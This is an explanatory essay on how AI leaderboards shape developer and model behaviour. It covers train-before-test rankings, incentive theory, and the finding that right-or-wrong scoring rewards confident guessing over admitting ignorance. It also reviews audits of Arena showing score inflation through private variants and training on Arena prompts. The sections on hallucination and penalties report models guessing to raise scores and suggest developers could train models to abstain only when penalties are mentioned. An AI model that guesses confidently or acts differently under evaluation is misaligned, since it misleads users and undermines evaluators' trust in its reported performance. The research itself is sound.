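If AI models differ in many ways, there may be no single correct order for a leaderboard to recover. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, provide the best evidence that models differ mainly in one way. They tested 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training each model on each benchmark's own training data. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed. The training raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks then put a random pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%. After the training, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores.

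This suggests that many apparent specialities are differences in preparation. The 24 benchmarks test language, common sense, science, medicine and mathematics, mostly with multiple-choice questions. None of them tests whether a model admits ignorance or reports its own work truthfully, so honesty could vary separately despite the strong common factor among these exam-like tests. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Chen and colleagues note that their game still works if quality is a weighted sum of several abilities, but then someone has to choose the weights.

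Access to the models' parameters is a more immediate obstacle. Zhang and colleagues could train their models because the developers had published the parameters. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep the parameters of their leading models private, so an operator could tune those models only with the companies' cooperation, and a developer that benefits from the present ranking has little reason to agree.

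The method also measures something different from an ordinary leaderboard. LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that uses it, ranks models by their potential after further training. This helps a firm that plans to train a model on its own data, but most people use a chatbot without training it further. They need to know how the released model behaves, and extra training could change behaviour they care about, such as a willingness to say "I don't know".

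Even with full access, the operator needs suitable training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, note that AIME, a widely used mathematics test, has no official training set. On another mathematics test, MATH500, one model's accuracy varied by over 16% depending on the tuning data, so an operator could influence the result by choosing the data. Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one solved example. It then trains the model on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding responses that match the model's own most common answer. With this method, accuracy varied by less than 1%.

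The results also support the idea behind tuning. Specially trained versions of one mathematics model had reported scores averaging about 27 percentage points above the original's, but the gap almost vanished once every version had the same practice. Models that had learned from a stronger model's answers kept some of their lead, so familiarity with the test did not explain all of the advantage.

### When part of the job has no score

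In Chen and colleagues' game, effort on the benchmark wastes money but doesn't harm the model. An older theory explains how a ranking could also make some of a model's qualities worse. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when an employer wants an employee to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, paying more for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. For example, a school that pays teachers by test results may get better results but less curious pupils. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that weak incentives, or even a fixed wage, can be better than strong incentives based on an incomplete measure.

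The same reasoning applies to a developer that can work on its model's ability, $a$, and its honesty, $h$. Suppose customers pay 3 for each unit of either, and the work costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + k\,a\,h$$

The number $k$ describes how the two kinds of work interact. If they compete for the same staff and computing power, $k$ is positive, say ½. The developer then adds work of each kind until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens at 2 units of each.

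A leaderboard now starts ranking models by ability alone, and each unit of ability earns the developer an extra 1.5 in publicity. The developer raises its ability work to 4 units and cuts its honesty work to 1. Customers still pay the same for honesty, but it now costs more to provide because the extra ability work takes up resources. If users gain 4 from each unit of ability and 8 from each unit of honesty, their total gain stays at 24, while the developer's costs rise from 6 to 10.5.

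The result reverses if $k$ has the opposite sign:

| How the two kinds of work interact | Honesty work without the leaderboard | Honesty work with it |
|---|---|---|
| They compete for resources ($k = ½$) | 2 | 1 |
| They don't affect each other ($k = 0$) | 3 | 3 |
| Each makes the other cheaper ($k = -½$) | 6 | 7 |

The last row could apply if, for example, a model that learns to check its answers becomes both more accurate and better at detecting gaps in its knowledge. Theory alone can't determine which row fits AI development, so researchers have to train models to win and then measure their honesty. Some benchmarks actively discourage honesty because they mark "I don't know" as wrong, which rewards guessing.

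If the operator divided the same reward equally between ability and honesty, the developer in the first row would do 2.5 units of each, and users' gain would rise to 30. This assumes the operator can measure honesty as well as it measures ability.

### How much each test item should count

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, use Holmström and Milgrom's theory to ask how a benchmark should weight its items. Most benchmarks count every question equally. In Haupt and colleagues' version, a developer chooses the work that brings it the best weighted score, after subtracting its costs and a penalty for risk. An operator that acts for society should then use the weights

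$$v^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1} M w$$

where $w$ holds the value of each item to society, $M$ describes how cheaply work improves the items, $\Sigma$ is the noise in the scores and $r$ is the developer's dislike of risk. For a single item with improvability $x$ and noise $s$, this becomes

$$v^* = \frac{x\,w}{x + r s}$$

An item with little noise should count for nearly its full value. If $rs$ is three times as large as $x$, the item should count for only a quarter of its value, because a cautious developer will not invest much in a score that depends on luck.

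On this theory, if honesty tests are noisier than tests of ability, even an operator that cared a great deal about honesty would be right to give it less weight than its importance alone would justify. Better honesty tests would inform buyers and also make it sensible to reward honesty more strongly.

Haupt and colleagues tried their approach on OLMES, a standard collection of language-model tests. They estimated value from a survey that asked 1,500 workers which of their tasks they wanted AI to take over or assist with. By this standard, every mathematics item was worse than at least one general-knowledge item on both counts.

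They also estimated the cost of improving each item. Training on example answers was the cheapest method for half of them. For 14%, the cheapest method was more pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and those items typically cost 29 times as much to improve. Equal weights would therefore steer a developer towards whatever it can fix cheaply with example answers, whether or not people need it.

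These results may not hold for the leading systems because they come from small models, with 4 billion parameters for costs and 410 million for noise. Workers' wishes are also only one possible standard of value, and Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out consumers and safety. The mathematics items might look much better under a different standard.

### Who games, and who does better work

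Developers with the same incentives may still react differently. In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) study a contest whose entrants can raise their scores in two ways. Creative effort, such as designing a new method, raises scores more for entrants with more ability. Mechanical effort, such as trying thousands of settings of a standard method, works equally well for everyone. Entrants receive a prize for their rank but also benefit from good performance itself, so they would do some work even without a contest.

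Qiu and colleagues compare what each entrant does with and without the prizes. They count an entrant as manipulating its performance if the contest makes it do more mechanical work but no more creative work. In their analysis, the least able entrants do this, because creative work gains them too little. More able entrants increase their creative work as well. Better AI tools make mechanical work more productive, and beyond a certain point all entrants do only mechanical work, so scores no longer show which of them are more able.

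Applied to leaderboards, this suggests that weaker developers would do most of the gaming. The prediction depends on mechanical effort being equally effective for everyone, which may be wrong for AI companies because large developers can afford far more computing power for trial and error than small ones. The analysis also leaves out tactics such as entering several near-copies of one model.

Qiu and colleagues looked for supporting evidence on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. They collected about 1,500 scripts from 28 contests held between 2010 and 2021 and had a language model label each technique in the code as creative or mechanical. Contestants whom Kaggle rates as experts used an average of 1.87 creative techniques, compared with 0.85 for the others. Within the same contest, the difference was about 0.4. The two groups did not differ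 significantly in the number of mechanical techniques they used. The experts' final scores were about 3.6 percentage points higher.

This fits the assumption that able people do more creative work, but it doesn't test the prediction about gaming. To test that, Qiu and colleagues would need to know what the same people do when there is no prize, but every script came from a contest. The measurements are also rough. Only 63% of the "creative" labels matched those from a stronger language model. Contestants had shared their code for about 3% of entries, and only 126 of the scripts came from experts.

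Qiu and colleagues recommend steeper prizes for the top ranks, which they find reduce the share of entrants who manipulate, but Chen and colleagues find that gentler differences between ranks weaken the urge to overtake. They disagree because their games allow different choices. Chen and colleagues' developers can respond to a bigger prize only by training for the test, which increases waste, while Qiu and colleagues' contestants can respond with better ideas. Whether large rewards for first place do harm therefore depends on how much of a developer's extra effort goes into real improvements, which has to be measured.

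### Keeping the tasks secret

An operator also has to decide what to test, and it may not know everything that matters. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this problem. In the model, society cares about a large set of tasks, but the operator knows only some of them, and the developer may know others. If the operator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything outside it. The paper proves that no fixed, published list can guarantee the best result for society if it leaves out tasks that matter.

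One solution is for the evaluator to keep its tasks secret and draw one at random. The developer must then prepare for every task it thinks might come up. If it overestimates what the evaluator knows, it will even work on tasks the evaluator has never heard of. For example, a developer that suspects there is a hidden test of honesty has a reason to work on honesty, even if no such test exists.

The bluff wears off as the developer sees which tasks appear. Truong and colleagues calculate an upper limit on society's loss that grows in proportion to

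$$\frac{m}{m + N}$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks the evaluator has revealed so far and $N$ the number of tasks that matter. With 400 possible tasks and four in each weekly test, the limit reaches half its maximum after 100 weeks. With 32 a week, it gets there in 13. But a test with only four tasks gives a much noisier score, so the evaluator has to trade a reliable ranking against a secret one.

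New questions of the same kind do not solve this problem, because the developer still learns which kinds to expect. The evaluator has to find out what its tasks miss, for instance from users' complaints, and change the mix. Truong and colleagues simulated this with skills estimated from 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. The loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected the mix, but rose at first and then fell if it shifted a tenth or a fifth of the mix each round.

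The simulated developer is an equation that maximises its expected score, so the results show how the incentives work, not how a company would behave. Truong and colleagues also concede that developers' beliefs are hard to observe and that secret tests are harder for outsiders to check. The tightest limit in practice may be the speed of correction. They report that HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

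## Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

On many AI benchmarks, a model that says "I don't know" gets the same zero as a model that invents a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring helps explain why chatbots still state falsehoods confidently. They revised the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) and added an experiment. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

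They claim first that pretraining gives a model a tendency to produce falsehoods, and second that right-or-wrong scoring discourages developers from removing that tendency afterwards. Only the second claim concerns leaderboards.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model should make errors even if all of its training text were true. Some of that text is false, which is another source of mistakes.

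Their proof links writing statements to judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the task is to sort them. Any language model can take this test if it counts a statement as valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above a certain cutoff. A model that hardly ever wrote falsehoods would therefore be good at spotting them too. Where sorting is hard, writing must go wrong as well:

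$$\text{error rate} \ \ge\ 2 \times \text{sorting error rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Both corrections are often small. For example, a person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates.

Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. On such facts, a model's error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the training text repeats them many times.

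A model could avoid every error by always replying "I don't know", but it would predict text poorly. After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to correct its errors, and can teach it to abstain, so the proof does not show that a finished chatbot has to hallucinate.

### The penalty rule

Suppose a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better on average unless $p$ is zero. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday still has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it names a random date.

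A penalty for errors changes this. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. A guess then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model maximises its expected score by answering when its confidence exceeds $t$ and abstaining otherwise. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9.

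A model might know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses on all 40, it can expect to get 8 right and 32 wrong.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty per error | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong) | 0 | 68 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 64.4 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 36 | 60 |
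| 0.75 | 3 | −28 | 60 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. Guessing scores 8 points more than abstaining under right-or-wrong scoring, but 24 points less with a threshold of 0.5. The higher-scoring strategy changes at a threshold of 0.2, which is the model's confidence in its guesses.

An operator can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving $t$ points for an abstention and none for an error. The operator still has to choose $t$ in either version. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the load limit of a lift, so no single penalty suits every question.

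### Which benchmarks give credit for "I don't know"

To see how common right-or-wrong scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. The leaderboards were HELM's main ranking of capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine of the ten benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining.

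The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain that this does not measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly but always stated 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

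Ten well-known benchmarks are not a random sample. HELM's larger collection includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, and some newer leaderboards subtract points for errors. But the same problem appears in tests of agents, according to *Designing for Doubt* (2026). AgentBench, for example, checks whether a database ends up in the right state, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that looked it up. GAIA, a test for AI assistants, scores only the final answer.

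### Two models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the problem using the results of two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short, often obscure factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard that ranked these two models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors as the other model. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the other model −4.

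Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison, this time telling both models to always give their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while o4-mini's barely changed, from 20.6% to 20.2%. o4-mini, the older model, had led only because it guessed more often.

The comparison shows that accuracy can rank the less reliable model first, but it doesn't show that developers follow the ranking. After o4-mini, OpenAI released the more cautious model even though it was slightly less accurate on this test.

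### Stating the penalty inside existing benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues propose that operators write the penalty into each question. The instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. The *Nature* version calls this an open rubric. Some exams for people work the same way, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. An earlier AI paper, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), used prompts that listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal.

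If models aren't told the penalty for wrong answers, a model that readily answers when unsure wins under a mild penalty and a model that often abstains wins under a harsh one, so the operator's choice of penalty partly decides the winner. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best at every level by adjusting how readily it answers. Operators can then test several penalty levels without agreeing on the right one.

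Kalai and colleagues want these instructions in mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench because they doubt that separate hallucination tests are enough. They compare hallucination with a chatbot's habit of opening replies with "Certainly". One extra test can cure that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But abstaining lowers a model's score on every right-or-wrong benchmark, so one test that rewards it has to compete with all the others. A single honesty ranking could still outweigh many accuracy scores if developers and buyers gave it enough weight.

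For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method of reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it finds that its answers disagree. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. GPT-5's average scores show the pattern, which was similar for the other three models.

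| Scoring | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with the method |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, scoring not stated | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Penalty of 1, not stated | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Penalty of 1, stated | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| No penalty, stated | 0.50 | 0.51 |

A developer that adopted the method would fall in the ranking under ordinary accuracy scoring but rise under open rubrics, with or without a penalty. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model no longer abstained in that condition and instead picked the better of its two answers. The method also helped when the penalty was hidden, so most of its advantage came from the penalty itself. Separately, stating the penalty led GPT-5 to adjust its behaviour and score 0.18 instead of 0.05 without any special method.

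### Public scores are not the training signal

A leaderboard can encourage guessing even though it does not train a model. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues say that developers use scores to choose their data, their training methods and the version they release. If a version that guesses gets the better score at each of these choices, guessing persists without anyone setting out to teach it.

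Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes between the reward used in training, the use of benchmarks to select finished models, and a company's product decisions. On this account, new scoring rules would mainly affect selection, and would affect training only where developers also train on the benchmark.

Training rewards often have the same flaw. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) explains that the usual reward for training on problems with checkable answers is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A developer that ignored leaderboards could therefore still produce a model that guesses, and reforming public benchmarks would not by itself change this. Adding a penalty for wrong answers to the training reward changes behaviour, at least in small models. Kalai and colleagues have identified a real incentive, but they do not measure how much of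 today's guessing comes from public scores and how much from developers' own training rewards.

### Users may dislike abstention

Wei Xing, an assistant professor, raises a commercial objection in the Live Science essay *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. He argues that users want confident answers to any question and that checking a model's certainty takes extra computing power. If so, companies that sell chatbots to the public would have good reasons to let the chatbots keep guessing, whatever benchmarks reward.

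This may overstate how often a cautious model would disappoint people. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of SimpleQA, but most people seldom ask such obscure questions, and a model should need to abstain less on ordinary ones. It can also give a likely answer and add that it is unsure. The penalty rule has no category for such replies, only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that benchmarks should handle hedged answers.

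They also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so each developer must choose how cautious its model will be by default. If Xing is right about users, the same preference would influence voting leaderboards. An operator can't fix that with a penalty, because the voters decide how much a wrong answer should count against a model.

### Models may misjudge their own confidence

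The penalty rule assumes that a model can estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is to be right. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) deny this in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that the transformer, the design behind most language models, continues patterns of words and cannot detect when it lacks a fact. If they are right, better incentives would not help, and only an external fact-checking system could stop hallucinations.

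The GPT-5-mini results contradict the strong form of this claim. When the model had to guess, it was right about 22% of the time. When it could abstain, it answered 37% of the questions and got about 43% of those right. Its accuracy would have stayed near 22% if it had chosen which questions to answer at random, so it could partly distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also links models' confidence to their decisions to abstain.

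Models are much worse at acting on a stated penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and warned of penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the same pattern in ten models and also asked them how confident they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, all ten would have scored higher under heavy penalties if a simple program had used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain.

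The four models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose. But without the error-reducing method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Today's leading models may handle penalties better than the older models used in all these experiments.

More abstention does not prove that a model is following the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) studied 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, an extra line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference, because the models were reacting to the wording and ignoring the number. An operator therefore needs to test several thresholds and check that a model answers fewer questions as the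 penalty for errors rises.

Poor results under open rubrics do not justify keeping right-or-wrong scoring, since a benchmark that exposes a weakness gives developers a reason to work on it. A bigger concern is that developers could game the new rule by training a model to abstain when a question mentions penalties and guess otherwise, which would raise its score without helping ordinary users. Learned caution can depend this much on a prompt's wording. Moon trained one small model until it answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, but when the prompt also asked for a short reply, it answered more than 90%. Operators could check for this by mixing in ordinary questions that state no penalty and counting the errors there too.

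## Audits and experiments on raising a rank without improving the model

A careful scoring rule does little good if developers can choose which of their scores the public sees. Arena gives them some choice by letting them test unreleased models privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), is the main audit of this practice, and it records what developers did as well as what they could do. Arena disputed much of it. In 2026, other researchers found further ways to raise a model's rank without improving the model, but they used simulations and old data, so their work shows only what a developer could do.

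### Private variants and unequal access to votes

Several of the auditors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began asking questions in November 2024, when a Cohere model seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals. Arena's staff then told them that some developers were testing several unreleased versions at once. Cohere had a commercial interest in the outcome, although the team also included researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other universities.

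Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They looked for private variants, which are versions a developer tests before release without a published score. To find them, they collected 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4. They attributed ten to Google, one to the start-up Reka and none to university labs. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

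Models sometimes misidentify their maker, so some of these attributions may be wrong. The three months also included the run-up to a Meta launch, which may make Meta look more unusual than it was. But LMArena does not deny the practice. Its *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside just over 400 public models.

Developers also received very unequal amounts of data. The auditors estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while Reka's peak was 3.3%. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt users send to the model, but if another company hosts it, the developer can request only a fifth of the data.

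Arena had also stopped showing most older models. It officially listed 47 as retired, but the auditors found 205 that almost never appeared. These included 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones.

### Why the best of ten identical models looks better than it is

A model's measured score is its true score plus some luck in which users voted and what they asked. A developer that tests several variants and releases the one with the highest score tends to pick a lucky one. If $N$ identical models have a true score $R$, and luck gives their measured scores a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best measured score is on average

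$$R + c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ depends only on the number of models. For normally distributed luck it is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten identical models should therefore score about 15 points above its true level. That is more than half of the 25 points that separated first from eighth place on Arena's Text leaderboard in November 2026.

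A standard deviation of ten points is realistic for a new model. When two models are evenly matched, the standard deviation after $n$ votes is roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. This gives 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena requires, and 6 points after 3,000.

Real variants usually differ, so part of the gain from choosing among them is genuine. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and so does the measurement error. The best measured score will then be about 22 points above the average. Half of that gap is luck, and the other half comes from voters' real preference for that variant.

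Singh and colleagues simulated the effect for a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. In their summary, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in their description of the simulation, testing 20 raises it by about 50. By the formula above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 to produce the second. Random variation in the votes is much smaller than either, so gains of this size are plausible only if voters like some of a developer's variants much more than others.

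In March 2025 the auditors also tried it on Arena itself, entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so two identical models should end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. The test confirms that luck can move a model several places, but a single pair can't show how far it usually does.

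In a second test, Cohere entered two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal evaluations. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. This is closer to what a developer would do in practice, though here nobody can tell how much of the gap was luck.

Singh and colleagues observed that Meta ran many private tests, and showed that choosing among the results of such tests can raise a developer's score. They never saw the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so they could not measure how many points Meta gained or find out why it picked the version it did.

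### Training on the questions that Arena's users ask

Developers can partly prepare for Arena despite its fresh questions, because users often repeat prompts. About 7% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. A developer with plenty of recent data can therefore anticipate some of the next month's prompts.

To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model in the same way, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Arena. They tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. For ArenaHard, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

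| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the score on MMLU, a knowledge exam, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the training taught the model to do well on Arena without making it better in general. The MMLU result can support only part of that conclusion, because a model could become more helpful in conversation without knowing more. Testing the model on real requests from people who don't use Arena would have been a better check.

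The experiment is an example of training on the test task. Singh and colleagues think developers probably use Arena's data to gain an advantage, but they did not observe any developer doing so.

### Arena's reply and what it changed

Arena replied that the audit contained several false claims. Its strongest objection was to the simulated gain of 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note accompanying the reply, points out that the size of this gain follows from the spread of scores the auditors chose as input. Arena ran its own simulation, based on real votes, and found that the best of 50 identical models gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. This agrees with the formula above if the standard deviation is about 5 points.

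Arena is right that luck alone cannot produce 100 points. It also argues in the note that a developer who picks a truly better variant has done nothing wrong, since helping to find the best model is part of a benchmark's job. But "better" here means more popular with Arena's voters. A developer that tests 27 variants and keeps the voters' favourite may be selecting for a confident tone or an attractive layout, and extra votes won't correct that because voters really do prefer it.

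Extra votes reduce the effect of luck on a score. If a variant gained 15 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes and Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the same total, about 5 of those points remain. The inflation is therefore largest around the launch, when journalists report the score.

Some other disagreements are smaller than they look. Arena said that the audit put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%, but the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the auditors' separate estimate for open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also pointed out, correctly, that the two identical models' margins of error overlapped, and that the 112% gain came from a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. The auditors had chosen that test, ArenaHard, because its rankings of existing models closely match Arena's, but this doesn't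 guarantee that a model trained for one will gain equally on the other.

It is harder to tell whether Arena favoured large companies. Arena said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that Cohere had tested nine since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It shows the strongest models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. It also denied that its policy was unstated, because it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear, and a university lab that didn't know about the option would have benefited little from it.

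In its first public response, Arena said it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, replied that this misses the problem, because the developer can see all the private scores before choosing which model to release. He asked Arena to state next to each top model how many variants its developer had tested and how they scored.

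Arena has since adopted some of the auditors' recommendations, as its current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* show.

| What the auditors recommended | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant | Developers get the results privately and may withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on variants per developer | No fixed limit, only "our system's constraints" |
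| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | Reasons for retiring a model, but no quotas |
| Show models in the way that reduces uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for users' experience |
| List all retired models | A public list, since June 2025 |

If Arena tested a model anonymously, it also marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. In its 2025 reply, it planned to do this only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its public release must now confirm in writing that the released version is identical, a rule that would have applied to the special version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in 2025. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, but the 2026 rules mention only "a fraction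 of the data".

These changes deal with luck better than with selection. A developer can still test many variants, release the voters' favourite and keep the other scores secret. The NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps its main claims, including the 112% gain and the 27 variants, though its abstract no longer names Meta.

### Entering copies of the same model

Even if a leaderboard published every score, a developer could release a few near-identical models and benefit from whichever one ranked highest. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this case.

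Hays and colleagues assume that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model says, which is favourable to Arena. An extra copy of a model collects its own votes, so it may score higher than the original by luck. It also adds a competitor, which slightly changes every other model's score. They prove that, with enough models and votes, the benefit of the extra chance outweighs the effect of the added competitor for any model with a real but uncertain chance of winning a ranking that its developer cares about. In their simplest example, ten developers have equally good models. If each enters one, each has a 10% chance of first place, but a developer that enters five copies has five of the 14 entries and a 36% chance.

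To estimate the effect of copying a model on Arena, Hays and colleagues treated the leaderboard's scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality and simulated new votes, using the same number for each pair of models as Arena had. A single extra copy lifted some models by seven places or more. The largest gains were on specialised leaderboards such as Coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. Gains were far smaller on the much larger Text leaderboard, and the best models gained almost nothing on any leaderboard. Copying therefore helps most in the crowded middle of a small leaderboard, where a few points can move a model many places. The researchers did not look for developers who had copied their models in this way.

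The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models in advance. No model may then score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1,500 and copy 2 scores 1,515 by luck, the operator lowers copy 2 to 1,500. If copy 2 scores 1,480, nothing changes. The developer's best score is always that of copy 1, so entering copy 2 gains nothing. The operator doesn't need to know which models are copies.

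In the simulations, this rule reduced the average gain from copying to about zero, though a few models could still rise by around two places. It also made the whole ranking more accurate, as long as developers knew roughly which of their models were better. But developers might not report this honestly. One that hopes to lead the open-weight ranking could place its open model above a stronger closed one, so that bad luck for the closed model can't lower the open one's rank. Hays and colleagues show that correcting each ranking separately would remove this motive. It is harder to deal with the fact that real developers add models over time. A developer that enters copies one after another could revise its ranking of its own models after seeing how the earlier copies did.

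### Adding other models to the list

A model's rank can also change when someone adds a different model to the leaderboard. If every pair of models has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry method ranks models by their average win rate against all the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, an election method that gives candidates points for each rival they beat. Adding or removing a candidate can change who wins a Borda election.

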